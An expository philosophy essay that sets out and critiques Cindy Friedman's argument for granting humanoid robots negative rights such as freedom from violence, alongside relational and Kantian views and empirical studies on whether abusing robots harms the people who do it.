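# Cindy Friedman's Argument for Granting Negative Rights to Humanoid Robots

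## The kinds of argument for robot rights

The philosopher Cindy Friedman argues that societies should grant humanoid robots rights of non-interference, such as freedom from violence. She reasons that people who mistreat something they relate to as human may damage their own moral character and, collectively, that of their society.

The debate about robot rights is older than Friedman's work. For a long time it seemed like science fiction, though in 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with an expressive human face built by Hanson Robotics. Sophia is a standard example of a humanoid robot, which Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, defines as a robot that replicates human beings in both its appearance and its simulated behaviour. A social robot is designed to engage people in interpersonal ways and can have any shape. Paro, a furry robot that looks like a baby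 seal and responds to stroking, is a social robot but not a humanoid one, and a welding arm in a car factory is neither. Friedman concentrates on humanoids because their human looks and behaviour together draw more realistic social responses from people than a robot seal does.

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it, like a driver who runs a red light. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so its treatment matters for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet an agent. Animals are also patients but not agents, and de Graaf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* that they count as patients because they can suffer. Most of the argument about robot rights is about whether robots are moral patients. Friedman (2020), in *Human-robot moral relations*, describes robots as "no more than perceived moral patients",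 meaning that people experience them as able to be wronged, whether or not they are.

A negative right requires others to refrain from something, such as punching a pedestrian. A positive right requires others to provide something, such as schooling for a child. For a robot, a negative right might forbid people to kick it, while a positive right might oblige its owner to keep it charged and repaired. Friedman argues only for negative rights. Northeastern University's *Should robots have rights?* reports that Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor there, also finds negative rights for robots a promising idea.

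### Tools and inner lives

The traditional view is that people cannot owe a robot anything. On this instrumentalist view, technology is only a means to human ends. Someone who smashes a neighbour's robot wrongs the neighbour, not the robot, just as if they had smashed the neighbour's car. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, stated the view bluntly in a chapter called *Robots Should Be Slaves*, using "slaves" to mean servants that people own. She argued that because people decide what a robot will be like, including what goals it has, they can and should avoid building one to which they would owe anything. She also worried that treating robots as persons would divert care and resources from actual persons, and would let the people who build and run the machines avoid responsibility for them.

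Most philosophers who take the question further begin with the robot's internal properties. Much of the reasoning behind this property-based view comes from animal ethics. Peter Singer based the moral claims of animals on sentience, the capacity to suffer. Tom Regan based them on being the "subject of a life", a creature with wants, memories and expectations whose welfare matters to it. Both relied on consistency. If hurting a human being is wrong because of the suffering, then suffering has to count wherever it occurs. The same reasoning would cover a robot that could suffer.

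The property-based view gives no reason to grant rights to robots that lack the relevant properties. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, wrote in *Do zombie robots have rights?* that for the foreseeable future there will be, at most, "robot zombies" that imitate consciousness and emotion without having them. Anyone who still thinks there is something wrong with torturing a lifelike machine therefore needs a different kind of reason.

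### Kant on animals, and the indirect argument

In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant argued that people have a duty not to be cruel to animals, but that they owe this duty to other people. He held that human beings have duties only to other human beings, since only rational beings are ends in themselves. In his lectures on ethics, he considered a man who has his faithful old dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep. The man breaks no duty to the dog, but he damages in himself the kindness that he owes to people. In Kant's words, "He who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

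The argument's moral claim is that people must preserve the dispositions, above all compassion, that their decent treatment of one another depends on. Its psychological claim is that cruelty to animals weakens those dispositions. The argument can be extended to robots because its moral claim does not depend on what the animal feels.

In an influential paper, *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, observed that people anthropomorphise robots that interact with them socially, attributing feelings and intentions to them. She asked whether this habit could justify limited legal protection, modelled on laws against animal abuse. Part of her case is Kantian. If cruelty to animals makes people cruel, cruelty to robotic companions might do so too, and a ban could encourage behaviour that people, especially parents of young children,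 already want to encourage. She also argued that if many people dislike seeing social robots abused, and the law is easy to change, that is some reason to change it. She acknowledged that protection could have drawbacks.

Anne Gerdes, who also works on robot ethics, drew on Kant in the same way. Friedman summarises both as arguing that how people treat robots may affect how they treat other people, so people should treat robots well, or at least not badly. Whether this effect is real is an empirical question. The analogy with animals does not settle it, because a robot, unlike a dog, feels no pain when kicked and at most plays a recording.

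Coeckelbergh raised two other doubts about indirect arguments in 2010, neither of which depends on the psychology. The first is that they may protect too few robots. If the point of kindness to robots is to preserve human compassion, one well-treated pet robot per person might be enough, and the rest could go unprotected. This doubt is much weaker if each act of cruelty does its own damage, since a man who is gentle with one robot and savage with ten others would still be harming himself. The second doubt is that indirect arguments give the wrong reason for objecting to cruelty. They justify the objection entirely by the effect on the person being cruel, while most people who object to cruelty think the victim has something to do with it. This is harder to answer. A defender can reply that a robot that feels nothing is not a victim, so the argument leaves nothing out, but this reply depends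 on knowing that the robot feels nothing.

### Coeckelbergh's relational case

Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can know this, and he bases his own proposal on that doubt. People disagree about which inner property matters. Some say consciousness, some say sentience, and others have suggested less demanding features such as interactivity and the ability to adapt. Even if everyone agreed on consciousness, nobody could prove that a particular robot has it or lacks it. Any demanding property also leaves out some human beings, such as small babies if the property is reason, a difficulty familiar from animal ethics.

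Coeckelbergh's solution is to drop the requirement of knowledge. He argues that people should be guided by how a robot's features appear to them within a concrete relationship and its social setting. On his view, moral consideration arises between human and robot, not within either one alone. For example, one robot might sit in the kitchen of a widower who talks to it every morning, while another of the same model stands switched off in a warehouse. A property-based theory requires treating the two alike, but on Coeckelbergh's approach they can call for different treatment.

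Unlike the usual advocate of robot rights, he thought that it makes little sense to ask about the rights of robots in general, since so much depends on the relationship, and that what people owe a social robot will probably be weaker than a right. He tried calling this "soft rights" but worried that the phrase makes it sound like a diluted version of real rights. He applied the same method to animals, suggesting that before asking what kind of creature a pig is, we should look at how people relate to pigs in meat production and compare that with how they relate to pets.

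The argument is weakest where it moves from doubt about what a robot feels to reliance on how it appears. Nobody can be certain what a fish feels, either, but biologists can study its nerves and behaviour, and the usual response to such uncertainty is to weigh the evidence and err on the side of caution, not to judge by the fish's appearance. Appearance deserves the least trust in the case of robots, because engineers design the face and voice to produce a social response. Coeckelbergh would say that no one has access to the robot as it is in itself, and that the objection assumes a view from outside all relationships. This may be true in some deep sense, but it applies equally to ordinary objects such as toasters, about which people seem able to form reasonable beliefs.

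In his later work, Coeckelbergh makes a more modest claim for the relational approach. *The Moral Standing of Machines* (Coeckelbergh 2013) focuses on the conditions that make it possible for people to ascribe moral status to anything, and uses them to gain critical distance from what he calls the "standard" approach based on properties. On this reading, the relational view is more an inquiry into how people assign moral status than a rule for assigning it.

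### Gunkel: can robots have rights, and should they?

David Gunkel, who wrote the book *Robot Rights* (2018), is the other main figure in what people in the field call the relational turn. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights* (2020), a popular essay, he asks both whether robots can have rights and whether they should. The first question is about what robots are capable of, and the second is about what people ought to do. David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is" suggests that answering one may not answer the other. Combining the possible answers gives four positions, which Gunkel works through in *Robot Rights*.

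| Can robots have rights? | Should they have them? | Who argues this way |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Instrumentalists: a tool cannot hold rights, so nobody should grant it any |
| Yes | Yes | Property-based theorists: a robot with the right inner properties would qualify, and people should then respect its rights |
| Yes | No | Bryson: people could perhaps build robots with a claim to rights, but they should not |
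| No | Yes | Darling: robots have no claim of their own, but people have reason to protect them anyway |

Friedman's argument is closest to Darling's, but instead of the "no" in the first column, she leaves open whether robots might one day deserve rights for their own sake. She says there is already enough reason to grant them some rights without settling that question.

Gunkel is not satisfied with any of the four, because he thinks they all assume that one must settle what a robot is before deciding how to treat it. His alternative comes from Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics comes before knowledge. Levinas thought that a person who comes face to face with another is called on to respond before working out what sort of being the other is. Gunkel extends this to machines, arguing that people respond to a robot, or fail to, before they describe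 it as a someone or a something. Levinas had only human faces in mind, and Gunkel acknowledges going beyond him.

In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima and colleagues (2021) read Gunkel as offering a direct argument, in which status arises from the encounter with the robot itself, and Coeckelbergh as offering an indirect one, in which robots matter because human beings, who matter in themselves, value them. Coeckelbergh might not accept this reading, since he complained about justifications that lie wholly on the human side. If the reading is right, though, his position is much closer to Darling's than the label "relational" suggests.

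Gunkel objects that because everything in Darling's proposal depends on how people see robots, it "remains thoroughly anthropocentric and instrumentalizes others". It protects robots only as a means to good human behaviour. The charge also applies to Friedman, who describes her own approach as human-centred. She can accept the description, which becomes an objection only if robots have some claim of their own that a human-centred argument leaves out, and Gunkel would need to show that they do. Even so, protecting robots for the sake of human character has a practical limit, since the protection lasts only as long as human character needs it.

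### Objections to the relational view

Miriam Gorr has objected that relational accounts make moral status depend on how human beings respond. A hermit whom nobody knows, or a member of a group whom everybody despises, has no warm relationship with anyone, but it would be deeply wrong to conclude that others owe such a person less. Property-based theories avoid this problem because the hermit can suffer whether or not anybody cares.

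Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian scholar of technology ethics, developed the most detailed challenge. In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, Sætra (2021) makes the same charge against Gunkel that Gunkel made against Darling. If a robot's standing comes from how human beings perceive and treat it, human beings are still at the centre. The "relation" is also one-sided, since what goes on in the robot plays no part in it. In the ethics of care, from which relational thinking partly descends, mutuality is essential to any genuine relationship.

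Sætra's next objection is that a theory based on relationships still relies on properties. How people relate to a thing depends on what it is like, and robots prompt social responses because their designers gave them features that do so. He gives the example of someone who grows attached to one Paro, a robot seal. If only actual relationships count, that person has obligations to this seal and none to an identical one on the shelf. If it is enough that people *could* form such a relationship, then every Paro qualifies because of its features, which makes the theory property-based.

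Sætra also points out that people anthropomorphise far simpler things than robots. In the film *Cast Away* a stranded man befriends a volleyball, and many children are devoted to a blanket. Either these objects have moral standing too, or somebody has to decide which attachments count, and Sætra asks who would decide and by what criteria.

Coeckelbergh partly answered the point about properties in his earlier writing, where he held that features count as they appear to people. That makes the theory consistent, but it doesn't resolve the volleyball case, because the ball appeared to its owner as a friend. Joshua Gellers, another relational theorist, concedes more and accepts that relations have to be combined with properties to some extent. Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh restated the relational position in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, their 2022 editorial for a collection of papers that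 included Sætra's, but did not answer the objections. They described relational ethics as a promising alternative and denied that judging a thing by its properties is the only method, or even the best one.

Sætra does not think that being human-centred is a fault in itself. He suggests that relational theorists might do better to admit that their view is human-centred and defend a moderate version. Friedman starts by admitting this about her own argument. She adopts the relational view's observation that people respond to humanoid robots somewhat as they respond to each other, but her argument does not require this response to give the robot any standing. The volleyball is therefore less of a problem for her than for Gunkel. She can grant that nobody wrongs a volleyball by slashing it, and ask instead how the slashing affects a man who had come to treat it as his friend.

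## Friedman's argument step by step

Friedman's early work was already more about people than machines. In her master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, *The Ethics of Artificially Intelligent Sexbots* (2020), she argued that no technology is good or bad in itself. She thought ethical conditions for sex robots should concern how people interact with them more than what people use them for. In her paper on human-robot moral relations, from the same year, she took this focus further by asking who the moral patient is when someone mistreats a robot.

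### The person as moral patient

Imagine a hotel with a humanoid receptionist at its front desk. The robot smiles, looks guests in the eye and apologises for delays. A customer whose room is not ready slaps it across the face. It apologises again, and he keeps hitting it.

Friedman asks how human beings can be moral patients when they deal with social robots, whereas the usual question would be whether the customer has wronged the robot. She finds three ways people can be moral patients. First, one person can act on another through a robot. If the customer got the robot receptionist to read out a vicious message to the woman behind him in the queue, he would wrong her, and the robot would only be the conduit, like a telephone. Second, a robot can act on a person, as it would if the receptionist gave a guest's room number to a stalker. Third, people can be the patients of their own conduct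 towards a robot. The customer who hits the receptionist is the moral agent, and on Friedman's view he may also suffer the moral harm.

The vicious message and the leaked room number also harm people, but those harms are not reasons to avoid hitting the robot receptionist. The harm the customer does to himself by hitting it would be a reason, whatever the robot feels, since nobody disputes that the customer is a moral patient. Friedman needs only two further claims: that people perceive the robot as conscious, and that treating it immorally may harm them morally. She sees this as a way around the debates about robot consciousness, which she thinks often slow down discussion of problems people already face with robots.

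Friedman replaces a question that may have no answer with questions that psychologists can study. That seems worthwhile, but it makes her argument depend on what they find.

Calling the customer a "patient" of his own action is a little odd, because a moral patient is normally someone whom others can wrong. Kant believed in duties to oneself, so he could say that the customer wrongs himself. Someone who rejects such duties would say that the customer has only made himself worse, as a smoker makes himself ill. The difference matters for rights because many people think adults should be free to harm themselves. An argument for restraining the customer is stronger if his action could also harm other people.

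### From harm to rights

Friedman brought in those other people in *Granting Negative Rights to Humanoid Robots*, a paper for the 2022 Robophilosophy conference that came out in 2023. In her summary, which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, reprints in part, she writes that granting the rights "will prevent moral degradation to our human society". Her reasoning can be reconstructed in four steps, though the numbering is not hers:

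1. Humanoid robots are so like human beings that people relate to them in a human-like way.
2. If people treat the robots immorally within such relations, they may damage their own moral fibre and, collectively, that of society.
3. Inhibiting the immoral treatment of humanoid robots therefore protects the moral fibre of society.
4. So people should grant humanoid robots at least negative rights.

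The customer in the first premise can know that the receptionist is a robot. Friedman writes in her 2025 article that today's humanoids are fairly rudimentary and a long way from passing as human. People relate to them socially and emotionally while knowing that they are artefacts. She cites research suggesting that when a robot both looks and behaves like a human, the brain interprets its behaviour as if a person had produced it.

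The 2020 paper was about social robots of any shape, while the 2022 one covers only humanoids. But people's responses to humanoids and other social robots differ in degree, not in kind, and some people become very attached to robots that look nothing like a person. When Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop supporting older models of its robot dog AIBO, some owners took this to mean their pets would die, and people held funerals for the machines. The 2020 argument would apply to someone who beat an AIBO in front of its owner, but the 2022 argument would not.

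The word "immorally" in the second premise is a problem, because it is not obvious what makes hitting the receptionist immoral if it cannot be wronged. Friedman's argument would be circular if hitting it were immoral because it damages the customer's character, and the damage came from the immorality. The best solution is probably to read "immoral treatment" as treatment that would be immoral if the robot were what people perceive it to be. The customer sees something that looks like a person apologising to him, and he hits it anyway. On this reading, he damages his character by overriding his normal response to a human face, even if the robot cannot be wronged.

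Friedman also hedges the premise. She says that people *may* damage their moral fibre, yet she concludes that the rights *will* prevent moral degradation. Strictly, this premise supports only the claim that the rights would reduce a risk. That could still be enough to justify them, depending on how large the risk is and what drawbacks the rights would have. Her 2025 article gives one reason to act early, which is that the bad effects of a technology are hard to counteract once it is entrenched. She makes that point about developing humanoid robots in general, but it applies here too.

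One bad-tempered customer is not enough to damage the moral fibre of a society. The harm could become collective in two ways: many people might treat robots this way, or bystanders, including children, might see it in the lobby and learn that they may treat a person behind a desk the same way. If the harm spreads only through imitation, a man who beats a robot alone in his garage endangers only himself and the people he later deals with.

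The move from the third step to the fourth relies on an unstated premise, that rights are a suitable means of inhibiting the treatment. There are other means, such as not creating the robots. In *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter written with Friedman and others, Nyholm (2023) recalls his earlier proposal that people should avoid creating humanoid robots unless they bring a clear and morally significant benefit, as they might in therapy. A hotel that followed this advice would put a touchscreen on the desk instead of a humanoid robot, and the first premise would no longer apply.

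Friedman defends these rights mainly as a protection for people, "not necessarily only for the sake of robots". This wording is less restrictive than her 2020 statement that robots are no more than perceived moral patients. The two are consistent if the earlier statement is about present robots and the later one allows for future ones. Her 2025 article supports that reading. In it, she denies that *current* robots are real moral patients, because no treatment, good or bad, feels like anything to them. If a future robot receptionist could feel the slap, the customer would wrong it as well as harm himself. Friedman's argument about the harm to him would still apply, alongside a new argument about the wrong to the robot.

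### The receptionist and the vending machine

Suppose the same customer loses his temper with a vending machine that has taken his money, and hits it just as hard. The hotel can make him pay for the damage in either case. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who opposes robot rights, would see no wrong in either case beyond the damage. According to Nyholm, Müller holds that people can no more wrong a social robot than a pencil or a toaster.

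Friedman can agree with Müller about the robot. For her, the two cases differ because the customer doesn't relate to the vending machine as a person, so her first premise is false of it. Hitting it may still be bad for him, since a man who regularly beats machines is practising his bad temper. But her argument requires something closer to cruelty, which is a different fault.

Property law protects the robot receptionist only as long as its owner wants it protected. If the hotel's owner beats the robot every night after closing, or charges guests to hit it with a baseball bat, he violates nobody's property rights. Friedman's argument still applies to him and his guests, because they face the same human-like figure that a stranger would. A right against violence that bound owners as well as strangers would therefore go beyond the existing rules on damage.

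### What the rights would forbid

People can respect the robot receptionist's freedom from violence by leaving it alone. The right would forbid customers from slapping it and its owner from beating it, but need not prevent staff from switching it off at night or the hotel from returning it and hiring a person.

Violence shouldn't be defined by physical damage, because a technician who takes off the receptionist's arm to replace a motor does the same thing to the machine as a vandal who tears it off, but only the vandal is acting out an attack on a person. An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance is a harder case. He may feel no hostility, yet people have reacted with shock when developers kicked a robot. Friedman has little reason to stop him if the harm occurs in the mind of the person kicking, but she has some reason to ask him to do it in private if the harm spreads through the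 people watching.

Friedman also mentions freedom from discrimination. One possible reading is that people must not treat a robot worse because it is a robot. A guest who walked past a robot receptionist to queue for a human clerk might then be violating the robot's rights, which seems wrong. Preferring to deal with a person is not a vice, and Friedman worries in her 2025 article that relationships with robots could crowd out relationships between people. A rule that discouraged people from choosing each other would increase that risk.

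The other possibility is that people would have to refrain from treating a robot worse because of the kind of *human being* it resembles. Suppose the receptionist has the face of a black woman, and the customer insults it in racist and sexist terms. He could direct the same attitudes at the next black woman he meets, so Friedman's concern about character applies directly. Nyholm's chapter reports researchers' related worry that giving female features to robots in service and caring jobs may reinforce assumptions about what women are for. But customers would not solve that problem by treating the robot well, because the hotel and the manufacturer chose its face and its job.

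Under a positive right, somebody might also have to repair the receptionist after the attack, keep it charged or go on updating its software, as AIBO's owners would have liked Sony to do. Friedman's argument does not obviously rule this out, and her phrase "at least" leaves the matter open. If hitting a robot that pleads for mercy can harden a person, then perhaps walking past one that calls for help can too. The main difference is that refraining from violence requires very little of people, while maintaining every humanoid robot would take money and work that they could spend on each other.

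### Coeckelbergh's indirect moral standing

The closest relative of Friedman's argument is one that Coeckelbergh published in 2021. He again set aside the question of what robots are like inside, but this time he proposed that they could have *indirect* moral standing, which a robot gets from its importance to human beings. Like Darling, he started from Kant's dog. He gave four conditions, any one of which would be sufficient:

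- Other people would see someone who did something bad to the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to human beings.
- A human user has become attached to the robot and feels empathy for it.
- The robot takes part in an activity with people, such as play or work, that ought to continue.
- Users seriously doubt whether the robot has moral standing.

The hotel's robot receptionist could meet all of these. The other guests think the customer is vicious. The night porter, who has worked beside the robot for two years, is fond of it and cannot run the desk alone. A child in the queue doesn't know whether the robot feels pain.

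Friedman's argument is most like the condition about bad people, but she is concerned with actual damage, while Coeckelbergh makes virtue depend partly on how others judge a person. In a town where everybody finds it funny to hit robots, nobody would think worse of the customer, so Coeckelbergh's condition would not be met. Friedman's argument could still apply there, and the laughter might even be a sign of the degradation she fears. However, she has to show that the damage is real. Coeckelbergh points out that claims about consequences for other people need empirical evidence, which is difficult to get for digital technologies, and he words his condition so that it need not rely on such claims. As a result, his condition can be met when onlookers mistakenly condemn someone who has done nothing harmful.

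Coeckelbergh's other conditions cover people whom Friedman's argument leaves out. If a thief who has no feelings about the robot receptionist smashes it for parts, his character may be no worse afterwards, but he has hurt the porter. Coeckelbergh can object on the porter's behalf without saying anything about the thief's character.

Coeckelbergh and Friedman also reach different kinds of conclusion. Coeckelbergh grants moral standing case by case and in degrees, and expects it to be weaker than the standing of a being that matters in itself. An identical robot receptionist still in its crate would have little or none, though he allows that people might extend their concern to it by imagining a relationship with it. Friedman argues for rights that belong to humanoid robots as a group, so the one in the crate would have them too. Its human-likeness determines whether it has the rights, just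 as an inner feature would on a property-based view. The reason for the rights is still relational, since human-likeness matters only because of how people respond to it.

Friedman thus agrees with the relational theorists that people can decide how to treat the receptionist without first finding out whether it is conscious, but she disagrees with them about what the encounter shows. Gunkel thinks the robot's face may call on the customer to respond to it as an other. Friedman treats the customer's feeling of being called on as important information about the customer, which leaves open whether the robot is conscious.

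### Her place in the debate in 2025

In her 2025 article, Friedman groups her paper on negative rights with the work of Darling and Gunkel, who she says see people's tendency to anthropomorphise robots as a reason to treat robots well and protect them by law. She places Müller and other sceptics on the opposing side. She is grouping people by their conclusions, since Gunkel's reasons differ from both hers and Darling's.

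Nyholm's chapter sorts the field differently, by what could make a robot a moral patient. A robot might have morally relevant properties, imitate them or symbolise them, or people might relate to it as a member of the moral community. The philosopher John Danaher, for example, thinks a robot deserves moral consideration if it consistently behaves like a being that has moral status, whatever goes on inside it. If the receptionist flinched and wept as a human clerk would, and behaved like one in every other way, Danaher would count that in its favour. Friedman's case for rights doesn't depend on any of these answers, because the weeping matters to her for its effect on a customer who hears it and carries on.

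Most of the 2025 article looks beyond rights to how robots may change people's relations with technology, with each other and with themselves. Friedman thinks the debate has concentrated on how to classify robots. She describes two ways life with robots could make people treat each other worse. One is by mistreating robots, which her case for negative rights addresses. The other is what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. A person learns patience by putting up with other people's faults, and a robot that serves every need gives little opportunity for that.

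Negative rights would do nothing to prevent deskilling. A guest could always be polite to the robot receptionist, yet gradually lose patience with human clerks because they get tired and make mistakes, without violating any right Friedman proposes.

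## Does mistreating a humanoid robot harm the person who does it?

Two of Friedman's premises are empirical. The first is that a robot's human-likeness leads people to relate to it in a human-like way, and the second is that people who mistreat such a robot may damage their own character. Either could be true without the other. For example, a hotel guest might see a robot receptionist as almost a person and slap it without damaging his character.

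### Does a human shape make the difference?

For *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected a large set of stories about how people might treat robots. Each respondent watched a video of one of three robots. One had a human form and a projected female face, one looked like a six-legged spider, and one was a stationary block with a single eye. All three called themselves Ray and gave the same speech in the same woman's voice. Banks then asked for short stories in which a human treats Ray in a particular way, such as with care, unfairly, or as something to corrupt. People imagined a friend wiping Ray down every day with alcohol, a boss refusing to hire it because it was a machine, and a man moving it away from a power socket to charge his phone.

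Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, compared the three shapes using 1,395 stories by 465 respondents. Perceived moral patiency was largely the same for all three, with two exceptions, both related to liberty. People wrote more often about ceding resources to the spider-like robot, perhaps because they wanted to keep away from a spider, and more often about designing the human-like robot to be free.

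It is hard to justify giving rights only to humanoids if people can see a one-eyed block as a victim just as easily, but Banks's method probably hides some differences in how people see the robots. The prompts asked for stories in which somebody treats Ray well or badly, so even a respondent who thought of Ray as an appliance had to imagine it as a beneficiary or a victim. The robots also had the same human voice and talked about themselves in the same human way. Friedman defines a humanoid by its behaviour as well as its appearance, but Banks varied only the appearance.

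*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* reports a 2024 conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that differ in several features at once. Of the 11 features tested, those that most increased moral consideration included a human-like body and capacities such as expressing emotion and cooperating.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people one of three real videos of robot abuse. Viewers who saw people kick and shove a humanoid reported more anger (4.12 on average) than viewers who saw someone pull the legs off a spider robot (3.04). A simpler two-legged robot provoked about as much anger (4.19) as the humanoid, and viewers rated the two about equally human. But the acts also differed. Pulling off legs can look like an engineering test, while the people kicking the two-legged robot were laughing, so some of the anger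 may have been about the bullying rather than the robot's shape.

Voices and cries also affect how people respond to a machine's mistreatment. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* describes an experiment with a robot, a tablet and a smart speaker. Participants in that 2026 study saw the speaker, which has no face or limbs, as no less mistreated than the robot. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments in which Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot violently. They were more likely to feel guilty when the robot made a pitiful crying sound or widened its eyes.

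Friedman's claim is therefore more defensible as a claim about human-like cues, including but not limited to a human-like body. She could extend her argument to all social robots, the subject of her 2020 paper, but she would then have to consider whether shouting at a smart speaker violates its rights. Or she could say that humanoids produce the strongest responses because they combine the most cues. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify a sharp distinction between a humanoid and a robot dog that whimpers.

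### Judging violence and committing it

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, made the most direct comparison between a robot and a human victim. They used a spoof video by the studio Corridor Digital in which engineers torment what looks like Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas until it turns on them. The studio had drawn the robot over a human actor, so the researchers could show the same abuse with either victim. Participants watched 14 kinds of abuse, from insults and kicks to a gunshot, directed at either the human or the robot. They rated each kind on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

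The researchers recruited 166 people and excluded 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. The 59 who watched the human victim gave the abuse an average rating of 2.40, and the 68 who watched the robot gave it 2.53. Both averages fall between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", and the difference was not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that people think the two kinds of abuse are equally wrong. When the excluded participants were included in the analysis, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61, and the difference was close to significant. Each participant also saw only one victim. Someone who marked kicking a robot as "unacceptable" may have meant that it was unacceptable in a laboratory, not that it was as bad as kicking a man.

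The ratings did differ for the last two clips, which showed the victim fighting back. Participants found the human's retaliation more acceptable than the robot's (3.74 versus 2.99). Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this with an earlier study of 15-year-olds who had met a humanoid robot. Slightly more than half thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it away or crushing it, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. These views are close to Friedman's proposal, which would give robots freedom from violence and little else.

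People are less protective of robots when they are the ones doing the harm. In *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008), Bartneck and Hu adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. When the learner was a robot, people were less concerned about abusing it than they are about abusing other people. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) report in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* that every participant in that experiment went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, about a third of participants refused to go that far.

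Friedman's argument depends on how the person who mistreats the robot relates to it, but most of these studies measure how onlookers feel. The people who hit robots may be the ones who see them least as persons. If a guest slaps the robot receptionist because he sees only a machine with a face, he is not relating to it in a human-like way, so her argument gives no reason to think he harms himself.

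### Two meanings of moral harm

In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed written comments on the abuse videos from what appear to be the same 201 participants. Many who saw the humanoid or the two-legged robot condemned the abusers' character. One feared that people who treat a humanoid badly may eventually do the same to an animal or a person. Another thought that imitating a bully disrespects one's own soul.

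The fear about later behaviour is that abusing robots will cause people to treat each other worse, an effect known as carry-over. To test this, researchers would have to get some people to mistreat a robot and others to treat it decently, then compare how the two groups treat human beings. Surveys of onlookers cannot establish carry-over, since onlookers can be wrong about how people who mistreat robots will behave later.

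The remark about the soul belongs to virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle that judges acts by the character they express. On this reading, cruelty to a robot is a vice even if the person is always kind to human beings afterwards. An experiment on whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people could not refute that. Judging the claim requires an account of what cruelty is and evidence about the person's motives, such as whether he enjoys the robot's apparent pain or only wants to test its balance.

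### Sweeney's case against carry-over

Paula Sweeney's *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (2022) examines the causal claim as Darling and David Levy, another supporter of robot rights, made it. Darling pointed out that many American states have reporting laws that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney replies that the link may exist because some people are aggressive towards every living thing, so it does not show that hurting animals makes anyone hurt children. Extending the claim from animals to robots is even harder to justify, because people believe that a yelping dog is in pain but do not believe this of a robot.

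Levy worried that children who see their parents hit a robot will conclude that hitting people is acceptable. Sweeney answers that children also see their parents shout at laptops, and nobody expects them to draw that conclusion. She cites a 2021 study suggesting that children don't carry the conversational habits they practise with artificial agents into their conversations with people.

Sweeney explains this with a theory she calls fictional dualism. In her view, a social robot is a mechanical object combined with a fictional character that people create in their minds as they interact with it. The character can move them emotionally, as a film can. But Sweeney expects distress at a robot's pain to fade quickly, just as people who leave a cinema in tears are often laughing about it minutes later.

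She also looks at activities in which people already practise violence. She finds the evidence hopelessly weak for newspapers' claims that video games caused school shootings, and cites research in which teenagers who play games, including violent ones, tend to have good mental health and close families. Like the link between games and shootings, these findings are correlations, so they can't show that games are harmless. Her other example is sport, where crowds that include children cheer as boxers beat each other and society does not seem to suffer for it. But boxers agree to fight under rules, whereas a robot that pleads for its attacker to stop is imitating someone who has not agreed.

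Kicking a humanoid robot is physically much more like kicking a person than pressing a button on a game controller is. Sweeney concedes this but thinks the experience still differs from kicking a person, because the robot has no warm skin, sweat or blood, and above all because the attacker believes it feels nothing. In her view, that belief leaves the emotional barrier to hurting a living thing intact. She also thinks attacking robots could conceivably help people let off steam.

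Sweeney fears that rights for robots would become a regulatory hurdle in health and social care. The robot Paro can keep a dementia patient company where a live animal would be an ethical risk, and another robot, NAO, is used with autistic children. Her worry applies more to broad rights than to a ban on violence, which would not stop a nursing home from buying Paro, though it might cause trouble for a confused patient who hits it. The use of NAO is also hard to reconcile with her scepticism, because an autistic child can learn social skills from a robot only if what the child practises with it carries over to people.

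### Experiments on carry-over

Some recent experiments suggest that dealing with machines affects how people treat each other. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) report two experiments in which 4,171 participants made decisions with a partner they believed to be a human or a bot. Those who had dealt with a bot were afterwards less cooperative towards a new human partner. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) found that people who had done a creative task with an AI then rated another person's work more negatively than people who thought they had worked with a human.

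These results count against Sweeney's picture of two separate worlds, but they offer Friedman only limited support. Working with a machine made the participants less generous even though they had not abused it, so a right against violence would not have prevented the effect.

PsyPost describes five experiments that tested whether seeing social and emotional abilities in an AI makes people more willing to mistreat human employees. In one experiment with 195 participants, some watched the robot Atlas dance energetically. The proposed explanation is that human beings seem less special when machines seem more human. If so, a humanoid could affect how people treat each other even if no one mistreats the robot.

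*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* deals more directly with abuse, describing two possible effects of ranting at a chatbot. The person may become less likely to lash out at people, which it calls "relief", or more likely to, which it calls "practice". It considers practice more likely on the evidence so far, which goes against Sweeney's idea about letting off steam. But *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear how people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects their real-life interactions.

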